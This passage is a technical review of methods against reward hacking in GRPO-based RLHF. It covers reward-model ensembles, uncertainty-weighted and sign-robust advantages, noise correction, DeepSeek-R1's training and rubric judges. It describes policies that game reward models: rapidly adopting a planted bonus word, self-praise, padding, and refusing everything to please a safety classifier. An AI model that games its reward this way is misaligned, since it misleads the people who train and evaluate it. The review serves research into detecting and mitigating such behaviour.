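$$v\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\gamma\Big),$$

a standard identity on which Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, build their analysis. With a correlation of 0.5, three models remove a third of the variance and ten remove 45%, and no number of models can remove more than half. Afrin and Shihab also show that disagreement includes each model's arbitrary offset for the prompt. In GRPO these offsets don't matter, so a trainer who wants to use disagreement should first subtract each model's own group mean.

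*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. Ensembles did better than single models, and ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

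### An interval around each score

Running several large reward models at every step takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes UARM, a method in which one reward model produces both a score and a measure of its uncertainty. The model learns from numerical ratings instead of pairwise comparisons. For each answer, it predicts a series of quantiles, which are values that the rating should fall below with a stated probability. The training loss weights overestimates and underestimates according to the quantile. For the 90% quantile, it penalizes a prediction that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. The median is used as the answer's score.

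The next step calibrates these predictions on ratings held out from training, which are 20% of the training data in the experiments. The predicted quantiles divide the rating scale into $K$ slices, each with a predicted probability of $1/K$. For each held-out answer, the procedure finds the smallest number of slices $m$ for which the narrowest run of $m$ adjacent slices contains the actual rating. It then picks the smallest $m$ that is enough for 90% of the held-out answers. A new answer's interval is its narrowest run of that many slices. If new answers come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, at least 90% of the intervals will contain the actual rating on average.

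UARM converts the width of each interval into a noise variance $N_i$ and subtracts the group's average noise variance $\bar N$ from the observed variance of the scores. What remains, $S$, is an estimate of how much the answers really differ:

$$S = \max(0,\ \sigma^2 - \bar N) + \zeta, \qquad \tilde A_i = \frac{S}{S+N_i}\cdot\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sqrt{S}}.$$

The small constant $\zeta$ keeps the divisor above zero. The first factor is close to 1 for an answer with a narrow interval and close to 0 for one with a very wide interval.

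Pan and colleagues state that the formula reduces to standard GRPO when all the answers in a group are equally noisy, but this holds only for the proportions within the group. The formula also multiplies all the group's advantages by $\sqrt{S/\sigma^2}$, which is perhaps the most useful part of the method. This factor is 0.95 for prompt A, where the answers clearly differ, and 0.30 for prompt B, where they hardly differ. It lowers the noise share of the combined advantages from 50% to 17%, the same as centring does. In the variant where the noise variance on prompt B is 2, UARM's factor for prompt B is 0.07 and the noise share is about 10%, against 54% with division and 68% without. These results assume that the noise estimates are right.

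### A bad answer that scores 20

Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four answers to a request for a brief and practical tip. The first answer is short and useful and scores 8. The fourth is long, full of bold type and repeated buzzwords, and scores 20. The group's mean is 9, and standard GRPO gives the fourth answer an advantage of +1.66, close to the limit of 1.73 for a group of four. The good answer gets −0.15, so training makes it less likely. (These figures imply a spread of about 6.6 and scores of about 5.5 and 2.5 for the other two answers.)

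The outlier harms the good answer by raising the mean. Without the outlier, the mean would be 5.3, and the good answer would score 2.7 above it. Dropping the division by the standard deviation wouldn't help, because the centred advantages are −1 for the good answer and +11 for the bad one. The good answer would still lose probability, and the bad answer's advantage would no longer have a limit. Ranks work better here because the good answer is second of four, so GPRS gives it +0.125, although the bad answer still gets the most.

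UARM also leaves the mean unchanged. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 11 for the bad answer and 1 for the others. The bad answer's advantage falls from +1.66 to +0.30, as intended, but the good answer's falls from −0.15 to −0.26 because the formula now divides by the smaller estimated spread. The advantages now sum to about −2.5 instead of zero, so the update mostly makes the sampled answers less likely without favoring a good alternative. If the bad answer's noise estimate rises above about 13, $S$ drops to almost zero and the whole group has almost no effect on the update, which is arguably better. A simple fix would be to weight each score by $1/N_i$ when computing the mean, which would put the mean at 5.4, below the good answer's score.

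The experiments measure how well the uncertainty estimates identify reliable scores. Each method ranks test answers by its own uncertainty and keeps the least uncertain half. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in ratings that the scores explain, for that half.

| | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall score) | PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
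| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best rival method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM comes first on all three, but it beats the best rival by much less than that rival beats a random half. Each method also keeps a different half of the answers, so the numbers partly reflect which answers it kept. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues claim less reward hacking and better alignment than standard GRPO, but they report results only for predicting ratings and leave broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work. There is so far no evidence that the reweighted advantage produces a better policy.

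The method's interval measures the spread of individual ratings, not the error in their median. If raters consistently split on an answer, the interval can be wide even when the median is known precisely. Subtracting that spread from the variance of the medians could then suppress groups whose answers really differ in quality. The noise variance also looks too large. Taken literally, the formula divides the interval's full width by the normal quantile $z$, but a normal interval is $2z$ standard deviations wide, so this overstates the variance fourfold.

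### How easily an advantage changes sign

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged. They assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which cause training to make a bad answer more likely instead of less. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each advantage could change sign.

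A typical reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, the feature vector $h_j$, and its last layer computes the score as $w\cdot h_j + b$ with fixed weights $w$. The centred advantage is therefore $A_j = w\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature vector. If the weights change by $\delta$, the advantage changes by $\delta\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$, which is at most the length of $\delta$ times the length of $h_j - \bar h$. The smallest change in the weights that can flip the sign is thus

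$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius. It is small when the answer scores close to the group's mean or when its features are far from those of the rest of the group. SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by

$$\rho_j = 1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j},$$

where $\varepsilon$ here is a tolerance for error in the weights, not the clipping range. The result is the worst advantage the answer could have if the weights were off by up to $\varepsilon$. Take two answers with an advantage of +1, one at a feature distance of 2 and the other at 10. Their radii are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the first keeps 60% of its advantage and the second ends up with −1.

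Ono and colleagues allow negative weights instead of clipping them at zero. They set $\varepsilon$ to a chosen quantile of the radii in each batch, so a quantile of 0.4 reverses the sign of 40% of the advantages. Oddly, an answer that scores slightly above the group's mean is then pushed down and one that scores slightly below is pushed up, in both cases by almost $\varepsilon$ times the feature distance. The formula above is exact only for advantages that are centred but not divided by the spread, since that division would make the advantage depend on $w$ in a more complicated way.

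The tests used the gold-reward protocol of Gao and colleagues, with groups of eight responses and a proxy reward model the same size as the policy. The gold reward was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the two smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The table shows how often the gold reward preferred the trained model's answer to the dataset's reference answer. UWO used three reward models. BSPO restricts the policy to text the original policy could plausibly have produced, and AdvPO subtracts an uncertainty penalty computed from the reward model's training data.

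| | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
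| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO scores highest in five of the six columns. In the second column, BSPO leads by 12 points and plain Dr. GRPO is also slightly ahead of SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO's gains in the first and fifth columns are large compared with the variation between runs, but its gains in the other three are not. Several of the other methods' entries come from a single run.

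The ensemble did worse than Dr. GRPO on all four summarization tests and better on both AlpacaFarm tests. Its members differed only in their random seeds, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such ensembles do worse than those with separately pretrained members. Larger members didn't help either. An ensemble of three 1-billion-parameter reward models gave 5.9% in the first column. These results are evidence against this low-compute kind of ensemble, and I wouldn't extend them to ensembles with separately pretrained members.

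Much of the gap in the first column comes from when training stopped. Dr. GRPO peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, so perfectly timed early stopping would have recovered 35 of the 39 points. Retraining the reward model on the policy's own answers during the run, an existing method, raised Dr. GRPO to 57.6%, and combining this retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, quality collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO.

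Choosing the quantile is the harder problem. Ono and colleagues used the gold reward on the evaluation prompts to pick every method's settings, which a developer with no gold reward cannot do. Raising the quantile from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 20.3% to 60.0%, but lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 66.0% to 60.1%, which is worse than ordinary Dr. GRPO. More preference data narrowed the gains, and with 2.3 million pairs SignCert-PO's best result was 56.1%, against 64.1% for Dr. GRPO. These were single runs, and the reward model had overfitted.

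In an ablation, replacing the radius with one that depends only on the size of the advantage gave 54.3% in the first column. The feature distance therefore added about 6 points, and the rest of the gain came from the treatment of small advantages. This agrees with the earlier analysis of noisy scores, in which gaps near zero carry the least information. SignCert-PO thus has the opposite effect to dividing by a small spread, which amplifies small gaps.

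In the example of the four answers, the bad one has a centred advantage of +11 and the good one −1. SignCert-PO would weight the bad answer less than the good one only if its features lay more than eleven times as far from the average. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a large error on one answer shifts the mean and can flip the signs of the others. In this example, a flip might help by accident, because it would make the good answer's −1 positive.

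### Correcting for known error rates

*Noise-corrected GRPO*, published at the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, adjusts rewards by error rates measured in advance. It assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, with a true reward of 1 or 0, and that the scorer sometimes flips it. A wrong answer gets a 1 with probability $\rho^+$, and a right answer gets a 0 with probability $\rho^-$. The correction, borrowed from research on learning with mislabelled data, is

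$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the observed reward. A right answer has an average observed reward of $1-\rho^-$, which the formula turns into 1, and a wrong one has $\rho^+$, which it turns into 0.

Standard GRPO cancels this correction because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the spread removes the scale. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore replaces the usual divisor with an estimate of how much the true rewards vary, found by subtracting the variance that the flips add. In a synthetic test on GSM8K with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1, a small Qwen3 model reached 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with the correction alone and 77.9% with the new divisor, compared with 78.4% with clean rewards. The divisor needs a safeguard in small groups because the estimated variance can be negative. With these flip rates, it is −0.09 when one of eight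 verdicts is positive.

With centred advantages, the correction still has an effect, but a smaller one than the formula suggests. Subtracting the mean still removes the shift, leaving every advantage multiplied by $1/(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$. The experiments use one pair of rates for all prompts, so this factor is constant throughout the run. It is 1.70 for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model with estimated rates of 0.020 and 0.392. The overall scale of the gradient has little effect on an optimizer such as Adam, so the correction should mainly make the KL penalty 1.7 times weaker relative to the reward. An uncorrected Dr. GRPO run with the KL coefficient divided by 1.7 would test this.

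The largest reported gain, 6.7 points, comes from this setting. Llama-3.2-1B, trained with Dr. GRPO on AceMath-7B-RM's scores, rose from 52.5% to 59.2% on GSM8K. On code, where the reward model wrongly approved about half of the bad programs, one policy rose from 9.0% to 10.5% and another from 8.55% to 8.68%. In a synthetic test with centred advantages, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% on corrupted rewards with the correction and 65.7% on clean rewards without it. The paper suggests that the correction acts as regularization. A simpler explanation would be that the KL penalty was too strong to begin with.

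Preference scores fit this noise model poorly. The method turns a continuous score into a verdict by checking whether it is above zero, which makes sense for a reward model that classifies solutions as right or wrong. But a Bradley-Terry score has an arbitrary offset for each prompt, so zero has no special meaning. The four travel answers that scored 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 would all receive a 1, and the policy would learn nothing from the group. Helpfulness also comes in degrees, so there is no true label to flip, and a preference model's errors depend more on features such as length than on chance. The paper leaves continuous rewards and noise rates that differ between prompts to future work.

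One could apply the same model to pairwise verdicts, which really are binary. If each verdict flips with probability $p$, the correction again multiplies every centred win rate by a single constant, $1/(1-2p)$.

### Errors that look reliable

| | What it needs | Which answers lose weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble with UWO | Several reward models, all run during training | Those on which the models disagree |
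| UARM | A reward model retrained on numerical ratings, plus held-out ratings for calibration | Those with wide intervals |
| SignCert-PO | The reward model's last-layer weights and features | Those whose advantage would flip under a small change in the weights |
| *Noise-corrected GRPO* | Labelled examples for estimating two flip rates | None in particular |

None of these methods reliably detects a bias that the reward model applies consistently, and Afrin and Shihab prove that ensembles cannot. Suppose all the judges in an ensemble score long answers 0.5 higher than short ones. Either people prefer the long answers by that much, or the judges share an error of that size. Both explanations fit the same scores and the same disagreement among judges, so the scores alone cannot show which is correct. The argument also applies to a single reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*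 (2026), where language models evaluate the policy's solutions, several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one. With longer training, though, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell, as it had with a single evaluator.

UARM gets some information from outside the reward model, because it calibrates its intervals with ratings from people or, as in UltraFeedback, from another AI model. But calibration sets a single number for all answers, so a bias that affects one kind of answer widens every interval a little and doesn't single out the affected answers. The ratings also cover only the kinds of answers in the original data. Once the policy starts producing other kinds, the reward model can give a narrow interval around a wrong score, and Pan and colleagues concede that severe shifts of this kind may undermine the calibration.

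SignCert-PO could in principle catch an exploit with a high score if its features were unusual enough. In a small demonstration by Ono and colleagues with eight fixed actions, the two exploits had the highest advantages but still got small radii, because their features lay far from the rest. But in the language-model runs, feature distance varied little between answers with high and low weights, while the size of the advantage varied a great deal. The method therefore mostly down-weighted answers whose scores were near the mean. Answers with a habit that earns a large, steady bonus from the reward model, such as using the word "galactic" in Baldo and colleagues' stories, would probably keep most of their weight.

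Detecting such a bias requires a measure of quality from outside the reward model, and that measure also has errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a single stronger judge is the standard, its random errors look exactly like an error shared by all the reward models. They propose using two standards with independent errors and computing the covariance between the reward models' deviations from the first and their deviations from the second, which cancels both sets of errors. The method is most credible when the two standards work differently, as a verifier and a language-model judge do. Helpfulness has no verifier, so one of the two would probably have to be fresh human ratings of the current policy's answers.

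## Helpfulness training with preference reward models

A trainer can also limit the damage from a reward model's errors by using the model only briefly. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, R1, for 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning, and added general requests, with rewards from preference models, only for the final 400. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that more steps on such rewards may lead to reward hacking.

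### How DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful

Before that stage, the team fine-tuned its base model on a small set of example solutions, applied GRPO to reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, and fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, roughly a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning. In the last stage, rules still scored answers to reasoning problems, while two reward models scored responses to general requests, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

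The team trained the helpfulness model on preferences from DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model. DeepSeek-V3 compared two answers to each request four times, with the answers in random order to reduce bias towards the first. The team averaged the four scores and kept a pair only if the score difference exceeded 1. It also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, which removes the most obvious source of length bias. This left 66,000 pairs. The reward model had the same architecture as R1, plus an output for the score, and was trained in one pass over the pairs.

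Keeping only pairs with clear differences makes the labels more reliable, but the reward model is then never trained on nearly equal answers, which GRPO routinely compares. DeepSeek used the standard form of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so even small reward gaps produced advantages of ordinary size.

The other settings did little to limit how far the policy could change. In the first GRPO stage, the team sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step and used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a fortieth of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. The last stage kept most of these settings. The clipping range was $\varepsilon = 10$, so a token in a favored answer kept contributing to the gradient until it was 11 times as likely as before, and the clip never took effect for tokens in disfavored answers. The team also replaced the reference model with the current policy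 every 400 steps. If the last stage followed the same schedule, one replacement came at step 1,600, after 300 steps of preference rewards, and from then on the KL penalty kept the policy close to a model that already had any habits picked up in those steps.

The team changed one setting, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text. This probably also made the 16 answers more alike, which would narrow the gaps between their scores.

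So the protection came mainly from careful preference data and a short training run. At 32 questions per step, 400 steps cover at most 12,800 questions, less than a fifth of the 66,000 helpfulness prompts in the training set.

The table compares the last stage with the earlier GRPO stage, which used only rule-based rewards.

| | Rule-based stage: before | After | Last stage: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
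| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |

Reasoning rewards alone barely changed scores on the two chat benchmarks, so preference rewards probably account for most of the 25.5 and 16.7 points gained in the last stage. However, automatic judges measured both gains. ArenaHard's judge was a version of GPT-4, while DeepSeek-V3 labelled the reward model's data, but the labelling used ArenaHard's prompt format, so the reward model learned to predict verdicts given under much the same instructions as the benchmark's. The 5-point gain on IFEval is smaller but harder to dismiss, since IFEval tests explicit constraints such as avoiding commas.

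The DeepSeek team considers large-scale reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks without a dependable reward, such as writing. For those tasks, it used supervised data with human annotation and only hundreds of reinforcement learning steps. Other developers adopted the overall recipe, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as examples. It describes the mixed last stage as a way to polish the model.

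### GRPO, PPO and DPO on the same chat prompts

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, ran the broadest comparison of optimizers with a preference reward model. They used about 7,500 prompts from WildChat and an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. With GRPO, the policy wrote eight answers per prompt and trained for 120 steps, about one pass through the prompts. The KL coefficient was 0.001, as in R1. They describe GRPO as centring the scores without dividing by the standard deviation, but the open library they trained with may not do the same.

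Each model had two versions, one trained to reason at length before answering and one trained to answer directly. PPO used the same prompts and reward model as GRPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preferred and rejected answers without a reward term in the loss. The starting policy wrote the answer pairs for DPO, and the reward model scored them. The table gives the average over seven benchmarks of chat, creative writing, instruction following and knowledge.

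| | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 28.3 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 31.2 | 36.3 | 39.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 33.0 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, direct | 36.2 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reasoning | 37.8 | 43.0 | 48.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, direct | 32.0 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |
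| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reasoning | 34.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 | 43.9 |

GRPO came first in seven of the eight rows, but its average lead over PPO was only 1.6 points, and PPO might have done better with more tuning. In a DeepSeek experiment on mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the usual value of one hyperparameter but nearly as well after tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues also trained base models without fine-tuning them first. In that setting, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B to 36.4, while PPO left it at 10.0, no better than before training. A gap that large looks more like a failed PPO run than a real difference between the methods. DPO's lower scores are less surprising, because its policy never got feedback on answers it wrote during training.

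The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of optimizer. The reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 11.5 over the three chat benchmarks before reinforcement learning. GRPO raised this to 35.4 with the standard reward model, to 39.0 with a newer Skywork model and to only 14.8 with an older one called ArmoRM. All three reward models were built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so size doesn't explain the difference. PPO with the standard reward model reached 25.2, higher than GRPO with ArmoRM. Training on a random mix with many mathematics and jailbreak prompts lowered the score for GRPO with the standard reward model from 35.4 to 25.5.

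Bhaskar and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.1 to 47.7 in the reasoning version trained with the newer Skywork reward model. This drop casts some doubt on their conclusion that a strong reward model can preserve performance outside chat.

IFEval scores also fell with GRPO in seven of the eight settings. In the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B, the score dropped from 56.0 to 36.4 while the judges' scores for chat tripled. The team attributes the drop to the reward model, which can't easily detect whether an answer obeyed an instruction such as avoiding commas. R1 improved on the same benchmark, so the decline is avoidable, but R1 differed in too many ways to tell which difference helped.

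Both projects showed the helpfulness reward model only the final answer. When Bhaskar and colleagues had it score the reasoning as well, the seven-benchmark average fell from 42.1 to 36.4. A reward model trained on finished answers probably gives poor scores to rough reasoning.

They also deliberately added a flaw to the reward to see how quickly the policy would learn to exploit it. Any answer containing the word "absolutely" earned a bonus of 6.81 points, half a standard deviation of the reward model's scores.

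| Share of answers with "absolutely" | Step 0 | Step 40 | Step 70 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3% | 3% | 19% | 95% |
| Reasoning | 1% | 15% | 96% | 96% |

At a starting rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain the word, but it still took over within 70 steps. A short run like DeepSeek's 400 steps limits how many weak biases the policy can find, but a strong one can spread in far less time. The ordinary reward model also had biases. Training with it raised the share of answers that ended with a hook for further conversation by 18 percentage points in the direct version and 23 in the reasoning version, and the share that praised themselves by 11 and 22 points. Answers also grew by about 170 words in both versions.

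### Generative judges and rubrics

A scalar reward model returns one number with no explanation. A generative judge is a language model that reads an answer and writes an assessment of it, usually ending in a grade or verdict. Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to the prompt. The judge in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, receives a question, an answer and a list of criteria. For each criterion, it writes true or false and then a one-sentence reason, so the reason can't influence the verdict. The reward is a single score that combines the verdicts.

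In the experiments of *Tournament-GRPO*, a language model writes the rubrics before training starts. It gives each request five to seven criteria, covering matters such as completeness, depth and citation quality, and marks each one as critical, important or nice to have. Because these criteria then stay fixed, they can't penalize a habit that nobody expected, a problem that Baldo and colleagues' evolving penalties were meant to solve.

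*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains the rubric writer itself with GRPO. Each group consists of several candidate rubrics for one research question. A judge rates two reports on every item of a rubric, and the weighted average of the ratings gives each report's score:

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$ and $v_k$ is the judge's rating. The main part of the rubric's reward depends on whether it scores the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. Two further parts reward correct formatting and a language model's opinion of the rubric. Only the first ties the rubric to human judgments of reports.

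Rubrics make scores coarse. With $M$ yes-or-no criteria of equal weight, an answer can get only $M+1$ different scores, so with six criteria a group of eight always contains at least one tie. This limits how much the division by the standard deviation can distort the weights of different prompts. If the scores run from 0 to 1, the smallest nonzero spread in a group of eight arises when one answer differs from the other seven by a single criterion, and the largest is 0.5:

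$$\sigma_{\min} = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{7}}{8} \approx \frac{0.33}{M}, \qquad \frac{0.5}{\sigma_{\min}} \approx 1.51\,M.$$

A verifier is the case $M=1$, which has the limit of 1.51 given earlier. Six criteria raise the limit to about 9. Unequal weights raise it further because they create more possible scores.

As with a verifier, all answers in a group can also get the same score, in which case the group contributes no training signal. If the policy meets each of six criteria 95% of the time, independently, all eight answers get full marks in 8.5% of groups. At 98%, this happens in 38% of groups. But a single mistaken verdict in a group that should have tied gives the affected answer an advantage of magnitude 2.65.

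Judges make such mistakes partly because language models sample their words at random, so a judge asked twice about the same answer can reply differently. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) measured this by asking an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge the same yes-or-no questions 100 times at temperature 1. On average, 83.6% of the replies matched the more common reply for one set of criteria and 82.5% for another. Coin tosses would give slightly more than 50%.

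Wang and Xiong read these figures as a sign of high consistency, but GRPO is sensitive to the remaining inconsistency. If eight answers all deserve full marks on six criteria and each verdict has a 16.4% chance of being wrong, fewer than one such group in a thousand would end in a full tie. In nearly all the others, dividing by the group's standard deviation would turn the judge's random errors into full-size advantages, so prompts the model has already mastered would keep adding noise to the update. Averaging several judgments reduces this noise. DeepSeek queried its judge four times per pair and trained a scalar reward model on the averages, so the judge's randomness affected the preference data but not the scores during GRPO.

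Running the judge at temperature 0, as Wang and Xiong did in training, also removes the randomness in its verdicts. The judge then makes the same errors every time it sees the same text, much like a reward model.

### AutoRule

Wang and Xiong's method, AutoRule, adds rule-based scores to a reward model's score. To produce the rules, DeepSeek-R1 explains why the preferred answer is better in each of 256 answer pairs from the UltraFeedback preference dataset. It then extracts general rules from its reasoning and merges duplicates, which typically leaves 1–2% of the original rules. The remaining rules include being concise and seeking clarification when a request is ambiguous.

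During training, the judge decides whether an answer satisfies each of the $K$ rules. With $s_k$ equal to 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{RM}} + 10\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k - 7.5,$$

apart from a KL term. The experiments used groups of only two answers. The constant 7.5 therefore cancels, and, as in any group of two, only the order of the answers matters. The rules change training only when they reverse the reward model's choice. If there were 25 rules, each would be worth 0.4 points, and an answer that satisfied one more rule than its rival would win whenever the reward model preferred the rival by less than 0.4.

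The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback before training. The baselines used the same reward model. Two of them were meant to control length, one through its hyperparameters and the other through a penalty.

| | UltraFeedback, wins against starting model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled wins against GPT-4 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 10.8 | 6.40 |
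| PPO | 67.6 | 15.2 | 7.09 |
| GRPO | 75.9 | 15.1 | 7.68 |
| GRPO, tuned for length | 75.9 | 16.8 | 7.40 |
| GRPO, length penalty | 76.1 | 16.2 | 7.29 |
| AutoRule | 77.2 | 21.6 | 7.85 |

Wang and Xiong report a gain of 4.8 percentage points over the best baseline on AlpacaEval, a relative gain of 28.6%. The 4.8-point gain is more than two standard errors on 805 prompts. The gains on the other two measures are small, and the MT-Bench test has only 40 questions.

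Much of the AlpacaEval gain may have little to do with the content of the extracted rules. The judge's prompt counted a rule as satisfied only if the answer was also concise, so every rule also acted as a length penalty. With neither this condition nor the factor of 10, the win rate was 14.5%, slightly below plain GRPO. A run with only one of the two reached 16.5%, though the paper's text and table disagree about which one. Unscaled rules are worth at most 1 point in total, so they would seldom reverse the reward model's choice in a group of two, and one would expect a result close to plain GRPO.

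During a second pass through the training data, the UltraFeedback win rates of plain GRPO and GRPO with a length penalty began to fall after step 52, while those of AutoRule and the length-tuned baseline held steady. On AlpacaEval, AutoRule finished about 5 points ahead of the baselines. Each test used 128 prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of around 4 points. The results suggest, but don't prove, that AutoRule's rules slow overoptimization.

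### Judges' verdicts and people's preferences

Language models judged nearly all the gains described so far, and a judge can share the reward model's biases. If the judge and the reward model both overrate confident, heavily formatted answers, a policy that learns to write them will appear to improve on the benchmark for the same reason that its reward rises. Length-controlled win rates correct only for length bias. Changing the judge also helps less if the prompt stays the same. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judges during GRPO, and the much newer GPT-5.4 judges the final results. Both follow the same prompt, so both would miss any fault that its criteria overlook.

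Bhaskar and colleagues checked their automatic results with a blind human ranking. For 50 random prompts from WildBench, one of their chat benchmarks, people ranked answers from the two GRPO-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| | WildBench score from the judge | Human preference over the 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| 8B after GRPO, reasoning | 38.1 | 60% |
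| 8B after GRPO, direct | 33.2 | 40% |
| 70B-Instruct | 16.3 | |

Like the judge, people preferred the reasoning version to the direct one, choosing it in 62% of cases. But the judge placed the direct version far above the 70-billion-parameter model, while people preferred the direct version in only 40% of cases. With 50 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so a true tie could easily produce the 40%. If people really preferred the direct version 60% of the time, however, a result this low would occur in fewer than one test in a hundred. The 17-point lead that the judge gave the direct version is therefore probably due in part to features that people value less.

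People liked the two small models' longer answers on many prompts. The larger model often wrote lists with only a few words per item, which hurt it overall, but people preferred its shorter answers on some questions, including mathematics problems.

The human ranking supports reasoning before answering, but it is weak evidence about GRPO itself because it includes no version of the 8-billion-parameter model from before reinforcement learning and none trained with PPO or DPO. Wang and Xiong used GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges in their evaluation. Their only human labels were in the MT-Bench data, where the extracted rules matched people's choices more often than the UltraFeedback rules matched that dataset's AI-generated choices. A blind comparison of the same policy before and after GRPO would need about 100 prompts for a 60% preference to be two standard errors above an even split, and about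 400 for a 55% preference.

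## Training for harmlessness with learned safety rewards

Safety labels usually have only two values, while helpfulness varies by degree. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training R1's safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with model-written responses, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under written guidelines. Unlike the helpfulness model, the safety model learned to classify single responses.

The scores therefore behave differently. A Bradley-Terry score has an arbitrary offset for each prompt, but a classifier's output is meant to have the same meaning for every prompt. It also saturates. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, took their reward from Llama-Guard-3, a classifier from Meta that reads a request and a response and outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe". The reward is the probability of "safe" as a share of the two:

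$$r = \frac{p(\text{safe})}{p(\text{safe})+p(\text{unsafe})}.$$

Once the classifier is nearly certain, this number hardly moves, so scores pile up close to 1 or close to 0.

A model can easily get a high score from a safety classifier by refusing. "I can't help with that" is a safe answer to any request and takes no knowledge of the subject, so the classifier scores it near the maximum. A helpfulness reward model usually scores it lower.

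### All-safe, mixed and all-unsafe groups

The table shows three groups of four responses with invented scores of this type.

| Group | Scores | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 0.990, 0.991, 0.992, 0.999 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 | −0.003, −0.002, −0.001, 0.006 |
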